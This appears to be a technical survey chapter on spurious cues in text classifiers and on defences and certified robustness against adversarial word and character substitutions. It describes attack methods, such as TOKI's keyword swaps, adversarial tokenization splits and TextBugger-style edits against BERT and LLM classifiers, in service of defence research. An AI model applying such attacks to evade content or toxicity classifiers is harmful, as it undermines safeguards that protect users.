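Training a classifier on a cue can change how the network represents a word. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) selected Amazon reviews so that "book" occurred only in positive reviews and "movie" only in negative ones. They trained RoBERTa on these reviews and compared which words had the vectors most similar to those of "book" and "movie" before and after training.

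During training, words with unrelated meanings clustered together because they predicted the same label. The neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture" before training, and "flawed", "disappointing" and "wasted" afterwards. The neighbours of "book" changed from "library" and "store" to "perfect" and "remarkable". The same happened to "people" when it occurred only in toxic online comments.

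Chew and colleagues turned this change into a spurious score. They take a word's *K* nearest neighbours before training, *n*₁ to *n_K*, and after training, *n*′₁ to *n*′*_K*, and give each neighbour to a reference classifier *f*\*:

spurious score = (1/*K*) Σ |*f*\*(*nᵢ*) − *f*\*(*n*′*ᵢ*)|

Here *f*\* is the probability of one of the two labels, and *K* was 100. In an invented example with two neighbours, the probability of "positive" is 0.50 with "film" and 0.52 with "picture", and it falls to 0.04 when "flawed" replaces "film" and 0.02 when "disappointing" replaces "picture". The score is (0.46 + 0.50)/2 = 0.48, or 48 points out of 100.

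"Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the selected reviews and 0.09 after training on an unselected sample. "Film", which the selection did not tie to a label, scored 0.03 in both cases. The score clearly identifies the planted cue, but its definition requires a reference classifier trained on data without that cue, and a developer who doesn't know the cues may not have one.

Their remedy is to keep the network close to its pretrained state. One version adds a penalty to the loss for changing the words' vectors, measured by cosine distance, and another penalizes the squared change in every weight:

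Σ cosine distance(*M*_θ(*w*), *M*_θ₀(*w*))  or  Σ (θ*ᵢ* − θ₀*ᵢ*)²

*M* is the network, θ its current weights and θ₀ its pretrained weights. The two penalties reduced the score of "movie" from 67.4 to 2.3 and 4.8, respectively. Chew and colleagues report that their methods made accuracy almost equal on texts with and without the planted correlation.

A low score can't prove this on its own. They also froze the network and trained only the final classification layer. A frozen network's vectors never change, so its score is always zero, but the final layer could still learn to treat "movie" as evidence. The clusters may also result from relying on a cue, because a final layer can separate the labels more easily when words that predict the same label are close together.

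### Finding and attacking a classifier's own cues

Tests with planted cues don't show how often classifiers rely on irrelevant words in ordinary use. In *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024) collected correct predictions and had people judge the words behind them. They identified these words with LIME, which removes words from many copies of a text and fits a simple weighted model to the resulting changes in the classifier's output. Across six popular classifiers of reviews, news, questions and emotions, the judges found the words implausible as a basis for 19 of 245 correct predictions. This share depends on the classifier and on how people judge the words, and LIME's estimates are approximate.

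In one example, a BERT-based classifier correctly labeled an Amazon review negative, mainly because of words such as "back", "anything" and "through". Replacing ten words with synonyms didn't change the label, so the prediction would have looked robust under a near-synonym attack. But adding "back", "anything" and "through" to a positive review made the classifier label it negative.

Tung and colleagues automated the judgement in a program called TOKI. It collects the words that LIME finds important in correct predictions on training texts, averages their importance for each label and groups them by meaning. Words in groups close in meaning to the label's name become keywords, and the rest non-keywords. TOKI accepts a prediction if keywords and words close to them contributed at least as much as the other words.

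These lists also guide an attack. Like A2T, an attack from 2021, it uses gradients to decide which words to replace first and checks the replacements much as TextFooler does. A2T takes its replacements from a table of synonyms. TOKI's attack chooses them by their effect on the classifier:

- It replaces a word related to the correct label with a similar keyword that has little influence on the classifier. "Banal" became "insipid" in one negative review, which was enough to make the prediction positive.
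- It replaces any other word with a similar non-keyword that strongly suggests a different label. This adds a label cue while appearing to change only an unimportant word.

TOKI's attack had the higher success rate on ten of eleven datasets and matched A2T on the other. The number of replaced words is in brackets:

| Texts | TOKI's attack | A2T |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 80.0% (7.5) | 65.0% (9.8) |
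| Rotten Tomatoes | 50.0% (1.6) | 33.4% (1.9) |
| Amazon reviews | 36.2% (6.0) | 18.7% (7.3) |
| AG News | 19.2% (2.5) | 15.1% (2.7) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 45.8% (21.1) | 45.6% (21.1) |

The advantage was largest on Amazon reviews, where the success rate nearly doubled. But the comparison combines both kinds of replacement, so it doesn't show how much the cues contributed. "Insipid" works because it is weak evidence for the right label, much like the rare synonyms in earlier attacks. Some replacements also changed the meaning. In one text about mental health, the attack changed a victory against "depression" to one against "stressors".

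### From correlation to proof of use

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) connected the analysis of data, as in the word counts of 2018, with the analysis of a model's behaviour, as in LIME. It tested whether a classifier uses a cue that occurs in its training data. A correlation between the cue and the model's labels isn't enough to show this, because if most hypotheses with "never" are contradictions, a model that compares the sentences properly will label most of them as contradictions too.

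Their method has four steps:

1. **Propose cues.** GPT-4o reads batches of examples without labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text, such as a test for negation words in the hypothesis.
2. **Test the correlation.** After repairing faulty expressions and merging duplicates, the program runs them on 5,000 labelled examples. A pattern must predict a label significantly in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking.
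3. **Look for suspicious errors.** The program checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label.
4. **Remove the cue.** GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The Python expression checks the removal, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.

The second step measures correlation with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent. In the MultiNLI sample, about 53% of hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions, compared with about 28% of those without one, so the odds ratio is (0.53/0.47) / (0.28/0.72), or about 2.9.

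The last step measures how the edit changes the probability of the label *y* that the cue suggests:

Δ*p* = *p*(*y* | edited text) − *p*(*y* | original text)

Suppose the premise is "The shop is open". The hypothesis "The shop is not open" contradicts it, and so does "The shop is closed", which contains no negation word. If BERT's probability of contradiction falls from 0.95 for the first hypothesis to 0.85 for the second, Δ*p* is −0.10. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if the average fall exceeds 3 percentage points and is statistically significant.

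GPT-4o's 625 suggestions for MultiNLI led to ten final patterns. All ten passed the third step, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten, with changes in probability that appear to be BERT's:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared by the sentences | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | used | used |
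| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | used | used |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | used | used |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise; "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | used | not confirmed |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | used | not confirmed |
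| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise; "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

The last row is weak evidence that a model doesn't always use a cue that correlates strongly with a label, although Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof. The test had only 27 pairs of texts and about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The average change was about as large as for ordinary negation, where a test on 421 pairs confirmed an effect.

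The fourth row is much better evidence. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same data and tested on the same 78 pairs. The probability BERT assigned to contradiction fell significantly, while RoBERTa's showed no sign of a systematic change (*p* = 0.91). The correlation was identical for both, so only a test of the models could reveal this difference.

The size of each effect is less certain. A human reviewer found that five of 50 accepted edits for MultiNLI weakened or narrowed the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten weakened a contradiction and halved its probability, that alone would reduce the average by 5 points. The edits may also remove several cues at once, so Δ*p* can overstate the effect of any one cue.

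In film reviews, words such as "excellent" and "terrible" correlated strongly with the labels, yet removing them hardly changed BERT's predictions, and the method confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. This result doesn't show that BERT ignores such words, because an edit that keeps a review positive has to leave or add other praise, which gives the classifier much the same evidence. The test measures only whether a model needs a particular surface form when the meaning stays the same.

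In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the patterns included names of religious and racial groups, the same problem researchers had found in Perspective. BERT and RoBERTa both used all ten patterns when the edits could remove several together. Across 16 groups of comments, defined by toxicity and the identity mentioned, Ravuru and Srivastava found a lowest accuracy of 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's more extensive pretraining had made it less dependent on some cues in MultiNLI, but gave no such advantage here. Retraining BERT's final layer on a balanced selection of comments with and without the confirmed patterns raised its lowest group accuracy to 71.8%.

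The first two steps also work on data used to train and test newer systems. In RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers from language models, Ravuru and Srivastava found that length and formatting often predicted the preference. They did not test any model on these patterns, so the result shows only that the data contains such cues.

### Giving less weight to examples that a cue can solve

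Once developers know about a cue, they can reduce its influence during training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* does this with a model that sees only SNLI's hypotheses. If that model's highest label probability for an example is *c*, the main model's loss on the example receives the weight

*w* = 1 / (*c*^λ + ε)

with λ = 1.5 and a tiny ε that prevents division by zero. The training procedure then divides each weight by the average. An example with *c* = 0.38 has a weight of 4.3 before this division, and one with *c* = 0.91 has a weight of 1.2. The main model therefore learns relatively more from examples whose hypothesis doesn't reveal the label. "Product of experts" normally means multiplying the probabilities of two models, but this formula only reweights examples.

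A weakness of the formula is that it gives low weight to examples on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, even when that model is wrong. A hypothesis that contains "nobody" but does follow from its premise therefore also gets a low weight, although it is the kind of example that could teach the main model not to rely on the word.

Accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the share of predictions that agreed with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. Some of the remaining agreement does not reflect reliance on cues, because two models also agree when both are right. The hypothesis-only model's accuracy was 45.8%, according to the paper's results table. If its errors were unrelated to the main model's, the two would agree on about 44% of examples. By this estimate, the method removed most of the agreement above that level.

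Those figures may be unreliable, however. Elsewhere the paper gives the hypothesis-only accuracy as 57.7%. Two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% on the same examples must both be right on at least 46.8% of them, so they couldn't agree on only 45%. If 45.8% is correct, the model missed many of SNLI's cues, since fastText had reached 67% from hypotheses alone in 2018. The weights listed for some examples also don't follow from the formula, and the paper describes its comparison of different values of λ as simulated.

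Agreement is also an indirect measure. HANS tests reliance on word overlap more directly, and guessing gets half of its examples right. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MultiNLI with a product-of-experts method that used their confirmed cues and additional weights for each one. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained 4.1 points.

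## Defences and guarantees, 2019 to 2026

Product-of-experts training makes a classifier depend less on label cues, but it does not protect against misspellings or rare synonyms substituted for the original words. To counter those changes, a defender can try to restore the original text, detect the alteration, or train the classifier on altered inputs. A few methods are instead designed to prove that no alteration in a stated set can change the predicted label.

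### Restoring characters

Unicode has several codes for what readers see as the same letter. Unicode normalization replaces such variants with a standard form. The NFKC form, for example, turns bold mathematical letters and the full-width letters of East Asian typesetting into plain ones. Normalization takes almost no computation and reverses some of the stylized spellings that would otherwise produce unknown tokens or odd fragments.

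NFKC doesn't merge the Latin "e" with the Cyrillic "е", because they are different letters that look alike. It also keeps zero-width spaces and the control characters that reorder text on the screen. A filter can delete those characters and map lookalikes to one alphabet, but both steps can damage legitimate text. Persian spelling uses an invisible character between some letters, and changing the lookalikes in a Russian sentence to Latin letters would break many of its words. NFKC itself loses some information, since it turns 2⁵ into 25. It also doesn't correct "awfull" or "m0rtgage", which contain only ordinary characters.

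### Restoring words

A program has to use context to repair a misspelled or replaced word. The word recognizer of Pruthi and colleagues did this for misspellings. DISP, introduced the same year by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, is also meant to restore words that were replaced with other correctly spelled words. It uses two networks based on BERT. The first marks each token as altered or unaltered. For each token marked as altered, the second uses the two tokens on either side to predict the vector of the original word. DISP then inserts the word with the closest vector and passes the text to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

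The tests covered inserted, deleted and swapped characters, and words replaced either at random or with a neighbour from a table of vectors. For each text, Zhou and colleagues made 50 altered versions and chose one that changed the prediction, if any did. The table gives BERT's accuracy on SST:

| Defence | Unaltered | Character inserted | Random word | Similar word | Average of all five attacks |
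|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 65.0% | 53.9% | 65.6% | 63.5% |
| Spelling corrector | 91.7% | 90.8% | 59.9% | 70.0% | 78.2% |
| DISP | 92.3% | 82.8% | 77.7% | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| Both | 92.0% | 91.3% | 77.8% | 78.5% | 85.0% |

The spelling corrector was better at repairing inserted characters, and DISP was much better at repairing replaced words. On IMDB, DISP raised accuracy under attack from 85.7% to 93.1% and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews only from 94.3% to 93.8%. Adding the spelling corrector reduced the result to 90.9%, because it changed too many unaltered words.

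Most of DISP's remaining errors on SST came from detection. When Zhou and colleagues put the original word back wherever DISP had marked a token, accuracy under attack rose from 80.8% to 84.3%, still 8 points below accuracy on unaltered sentences. Restoration can also fail when a short text has only one informative word. In "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", DISP replaced the misspelling with "that", and the classifier labelled the review positive.

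Some of the altered sentences are not adversarial examples in the sense used here. For example, "Old-form moviemaking at its best" became "Old-form moviemaking at its way", and a reader can no longer tell whether the reviewer liked the film. The attacks also targeted only the classifier, so the results don't apply to an attacker who tests each edit on DISP as well.

### Detecting a replaced word

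A detector doesn't have to recover the original word. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, used ELECTRA, a pretrained network that had already learned a closely related task. During ELECTRA's training, a small network replaces some words of a text with plausible alternatives, and a larger one learns to tell which words are replacements. RTD-Guard uses the larger network without further training:

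1. Estimate for each token the probability that it is a replacement.
2. Mask the five most suspicious tokens.
3. Query the classifier with the original text and the masked one.
4. Flag the text if the squared change in the predicted label's probability exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 30 percentage points.

In one news item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". The classifier's label switched from science and technology to world news, at 54% confidence. After masking, the classifier gave science and technology 96%, so world news had at most 4%. Confidence in world news therefore fell by at least 0.50. The square of that change is at least 0.25, and RTD-Guard flags the item.

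The method works because the words that seem most out of place in an ordinary text are often names or rare terms, which matter less to the label, so masking them is less likely to change the prediction. A detector that instead masks the words with the largest gradients removes the attacker's words from an altered text, but it also removes "awful" or "superb" from an ordinary review, so the prediction changes in both cases.

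Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on a BERT classifier with AG News, IMDB and Yelp reviews. The attacks were TextFooler, its stricter version TFAdjusted, PWWS and BAE. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 10% of ordinary texts, RTD-Guard detected between 96.3% and 100% of the attacks. FGWS, the detector based on word frequency, detected between 62.1% and 91.0% in the same tests. Its weakest results were mostly against BAE, which uses BERT to choose words that fit the context. RTD-Guard still detected at least 98% of BAE's texts, so one language model can flag a word that another rates as plausible.

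RTD-Guard leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged, but it wrongly flags 10% of ordinary texts. When attacks are rare, most of the texts it flags are therefore ordinary, as with FGWS. Processing 2,444 news items with RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds, about four times the 8.9 seconds for the classifier alone. A detector that deletes each word in turn took 384.1 seconds.

The four attacks were not designed to evade the detector. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could run it too and reject any replacements it flags. Nobody has measured how many attacks would then succeed. The experiments also did not cover misspellings or triggers. ELECTRA would probably flag a string such as "zoning tapping fiennes", but a label cue such as "Thursday" can fit naturally in its sentence.

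### Training on randomly varied tokens

HotFlip's adversarial training used altered letters, and it protected less well against a stronger search. Another approach leaves the letters alone and varies only how the tokenizer splits them. A vocabulary that contains "revolution" as one token may also contain "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". Models normally see only the standard split in training, so they learn little about the others.

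In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about the spelling and length of words, such as which of four words contains the most b's. The model answered 94.0% correctly with standard tokenisation. When they split the same questions into tokens at random, accuracy fell to 64.2%, although the characters were unchanged.

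Steger and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on randomly split questions, comparing several ways to choose the splits. StochasTok, an existing method, repeatedly picks a token and divides it into two smaller tokens from the vocabulary. It can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" unless "revol" or "volution" is also a token, because the first split has to produce one of them. Their method, Uniform-K, chooses with equal probability among all the ways to split the whole text with a given number of extra cuts. With half as many extra cuts as there were tokens, the model trained on Uniform-K's splits scored 96.2% on standard tokens and 95.6% on random ones. The model trained on StochasTok's splits did almost as well, scoring 94.8% and 94.3%.

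The methods differed more when an attacker chose the splits. A greedy search tried many small changes to the tokenization and kept the one that most favoured a wrong answer. Under this search, the conventionally trained model's accuracy fell to 6.1%. Training with Uniform-K raised it to 69.6%, still about a quarter below the original accuracy. Steger and colleagues ran the search on the retrained model itself, so this is a better test than those of DISP and RTD-Guard.

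A larger Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, gained some protection without training. When the five solved examples in its prompt were split into standard tokens, the adversarial search reduced its accuracy from 83.8% to 18.8%. When the examples were split randomly, its accuracy under attack was around 50%.

Questions about letters are unusually sensitive to tokenization. On general multiple-choice questions, random splits lowered the larger model's score much less, for instance by 6.8 points on school science and 1.9 on practical goals. An attacker who can submit only text also can't choose the splits directly, because the tokenizer fixes them. Misspellings fragment words too, but they also change the letters.

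The only test on real misspellings used a tiny model, with 50 million parameters, that Steger and colleagues trained from scratch. On TokSuite, a test collection by Altıntaş and colleagues, training with random splits raised the model's accuracy on keyboard errors from 29.3% to 41.5% and on historical spellings from 35% to 50%. But accuracy on contractions fell from 58.5% to 41.5%, and the overall score fell from 37.5% to 36.2%. The reported percentages suggest that each of these groups has about 40 questions, so the gain on keyboard errors is five questions.

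Random splits add no computation once the model is in use, but using them in pretraining makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, because it also has to learn to predict the unusual pieces. The tiny model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 29.8 to 53.1. Fine-tuning avoids much of this problem because developers can vary the tokens in the question and keep the standard ones in the answer. Random splits don't weaken label cues, because a model can learn that "Thursday" predicts a favourable review however the tokenizer splits the word.

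### Proof by bounds

Certified robustness requires a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the prediction on a given input. A failed attack isn't such a proof, because another attack might succeed. If the set is small, testing every change in it is enough. Pruthi and colleagues tested every permitted single edit, so the 75.0% accuracy of their best-protected BERT is in effect a certified figure for those edits. But when words throughout a review can be replaced with listed synonyms, there are far too many combinations to test.

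Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, avoided this search by computing bounds. The small sentiment classifier from the beginning, which predicts "positive" if its word weights add up to more than zero, shows the idea. Suppose an attacker may make these replacements in "An awful, dull film with little charm":

| Original word | Allowed words and their weights | Highest weight |
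|---|---|---|
| awful | awful −2.0, terrible −1.7 | −1.7 |
| dull | dull −1.2, slow −0.3 | −0.3 |
| charm | charm +0.9, appeal +1.1 | +1.1 |

The highest score an attacker can reach is the sum of the highest weights:

−1.7 − 0.3 + 1.1 = −0.9

Since this is below zero, all eight versions of the review are negative, and "negative" is certified. The calculation takes one maximum per word instead of checking every combination, so it remains easy for a long review. If the list for "awful" also includes "frightful", with a weight of −0.4, the highest score becomes −0.4 − 0.3 + 1.1 = +0.4, and the certificate fails even though the classifier and the review have not changed.

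In this classifier, a failed certificate means that a successful attack exists, whereas in a neural network it may only mean that the bounds are too loose. Interval bound propagation, which Jia and colleagues used, starts with a range for each number in a word's vector, wide enough to cover all the allowed words. It then calculates bounds on each layer's outputs in turn.

These ranges can include combinations that never occur. For example, one unit might output *x* and another *x* − 0.5, where *x* lies between 0 and 1. If the next layer subtracts the second from the first, the result is always 0.5. But the method uses only each unit's range, 0 to 1 for the first and −0.5 to 0.5 for the second, so it computes a range of −0.5 to 1.5. Over many layers, the range can become too wide to prove anything.

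Developers therefore train the network to keep its bounds narrow, which restricts what it can learn. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) compared this kind of training with others on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers. This training lowered a CNN's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89.7% to 81.7%, and a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy on Yahoo! Answers from 74.7% to 54.3%.

### Bounding how fast a score can change

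Bouri and colleagues' own method limits how sharply the network reacts to its input. An earlier version, the growth bound matrix (GBM), limits the gradient. S-GBT also limits the curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient itself changes. If an attack moves the input vector by δ, the paper's bound on the change in a score *F* is

|*F*(*x* + δ) − *F*(*x*)| ≤ Σ *Mⱼ*|δ*ⱼ*| + ½ Σ *Tⱼₖ*|δ*ⱼ*||δ*ₖ*|

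Here *M* contains the largest possible gradients and *T* the largest possible curvatures. Training adds penalties for both.

Adding the second sum makes the bound looser, although Bouri and colleagues present this as a tighter guarantee. *M* limits the gradient at every point between the two inputs, so the first sum alone is a valid bound. With one input, *M* = 2, *T* = 1 and δ = 0.5, the first term limits the change to 1.0, while both terms together allow 1.125. Curvature would help tighten the bound if the formula used the actual gradient at *x* instead of the largest possible one. The penalty may still make a network more robust in practice, but the formula doesn't explain why.

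The paper's "certified robust accuracy" isn't certified either. It comes from running PWWS, the genetic attack and a third search for replacement words, and counting how often they fail. By the paper's definition, it also leaves out texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The table converts it to accuracy under attack for the CNN under PWWS:

| Training | IMDB: unaltered | IMDB: correct answers kept | IMDB: accuracy under attack | Yahoo: unaltered | Yahoo: correct answers kept | Yahoo: accuracy under attack |
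|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 72.6% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 62.0% | 63.1% | 54.9% | 34.6% |
| GBM | 90.2% | 76.3% | 68.8% | 72.8% | 66.2% | 48.2% |
| S-GBT | 79.4% | 80.3% | 63.8% | 63.3% | 88.6% | 56.1% |

On IMDB, S-GBT kept a larger share of its correct answers than GBM but had fewer to begin with, so it ended with lower accuracy under attack. On Yahoo, its advantage over GBM shrinks from 22 points to 8. With the LSTM, S-GBT was ahead on both datasets, at 76.1% against 68.8% on IMDB and 58.4% against 48.9% on Yahoo. S-GBT is therefore a promising way to train against near-synonyms, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by 1 to 10 points, and a stronger attack might still defeat it.

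### Proof by voting

Computing bounds requires details of the network that the owner of a commercial model may not publish, but randomized smoothing needs only the model's outputs. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) applied it to synonym substitution in *SAFER*. The defender makes many copies of a text, randomly replaces words in them with listed synonyms, classifies every copy and returns the most common label.

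Changing one word can alter only some of the votes, because the lists for two synonyms overlap. Suppose the random choices for "awful" are "awful", "terrible", "dreadful" and "horrific", and those for "terrible" are "awful", "terrible", "dreadful" and "lousy". The lists share three of their four words, so if an attacker changes "awful" to "terrible", at least three quarters of the copies can stay unchanged. The share of votes for any label therefore changes by at most 25 percentage points. If 80% of the copies of the original review were classified as negative, at least 55% of the new ones are too, and negative remains the majority label. With two such changes, only 0.75², or about 56%, of the copies are sure to stay the same. The negative share could then fall to 36%, so the certificate fails.

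The vote needs many queries for each text, and because it uses a sample of copies, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 copies and 95% confidence. Its method first uses a language model to keep only the most important words, then masks a random selection of these and fills each gap with a similar word. Before the vote, it discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group.

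The underlying proof comes from methods that leave the masks in place. If a text has *n* words and *s* of them stay visible, the chance that a copy shows at least one of *d* changed words is

Δ = 1 − C(*n* − *d*, *s*) / C(*n*, *s*)

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* words from *n*. A copy that shows none of the changed words is the same for both texts and gets the same vote. With two labels, the prediction is therefore safe if the winning share minus Δ is above 0.5. For ten words with two visible, Δ is 0.20 for one changed word and 0.38 for two. A winning share of 0.85 is enough for one change (0.65) but not for two (0.47). The certified radius, the largest number of changes covered by the proof, is 1.

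CluCERT multiplies Δ by a factor that it sets approximately equal to the winning share. In the example, this gives 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.38 = 0.53 for two changes, so the radius rises to 2 although the votes are the same. The approximation assumes that a copy's label is independent of whether the changed words are visible in it. This assumption is least plausible under attack, when the guarantee matters most, because attackers choose words that affect the label.

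Filling the gaps can also break the proof, which requires the original and attacked copies to be identical once the changed words are masked. CluCERT fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word, and that synonym may differ if the attacker changed the word. The radius applies only to the shortened text, and changing one word of the full text could lead the language model to keep different words, which might count as several changes.

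With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average radius was 1.58 words on SST and 3.51 on AG News. RanMASK, a 2021 method that doesn't fill the gaps, reached 1.24 and 2.78. Because of the approximations, these figures are estimates of robustness rather than strict guarantees. Wang and colleagues also ran real attacks on Vicuna, an open language model. TextBugger still succeeded on 41.3% of SST sentences and 29.8% of news items, and DeepWordBug on 31.2% and 26.9%. Accuracy without an attack was 91.0% and 84.3%, but the paper gives no results for Vicuna without a defence, so the defence's effect on accuracy is unclear.

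### Edits and additions outside the certificate

A certificate covers only the changes in its stated set. One based on synonym lists doesn't cover the misspelling "awfull", which is on no list, but one based on masks allows any string in place of a word, so it covers misspellings as long as the number of words stays the same. It doesn't cover TextBugger's "wea k", which splits one word into two.

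Certificates for edit distance address this gap. Abad Rocamora, the lead developer of Charmer, studied them with Chrysos and Cevher (2025) in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. Under Levenshtein distance, the usual form of edit distance, a certificate for distance 2 covers every misspelling, split word or stray symbol that takes at most two edits. Even a distance this small would be useful, since Charmer needed only 1.5 edits on average to fool BERT on SST. Checking every edited version would be impractical, because Charmer's alphabet allows roughly 70 million pairs of edits in an average SST sentence.

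These certificates mostly do not cover trigger words. The review with "awful", "dull" and "charm" had a certificate against the first list of synonyms, but adding "on Thursday in Lisbon" still changes its label. The certificate was correct, because it covered only replacements and this phrase is an addition. A certificate for edit distance does cover additions, but this phrase takes 22 character insertions, including the spaces.
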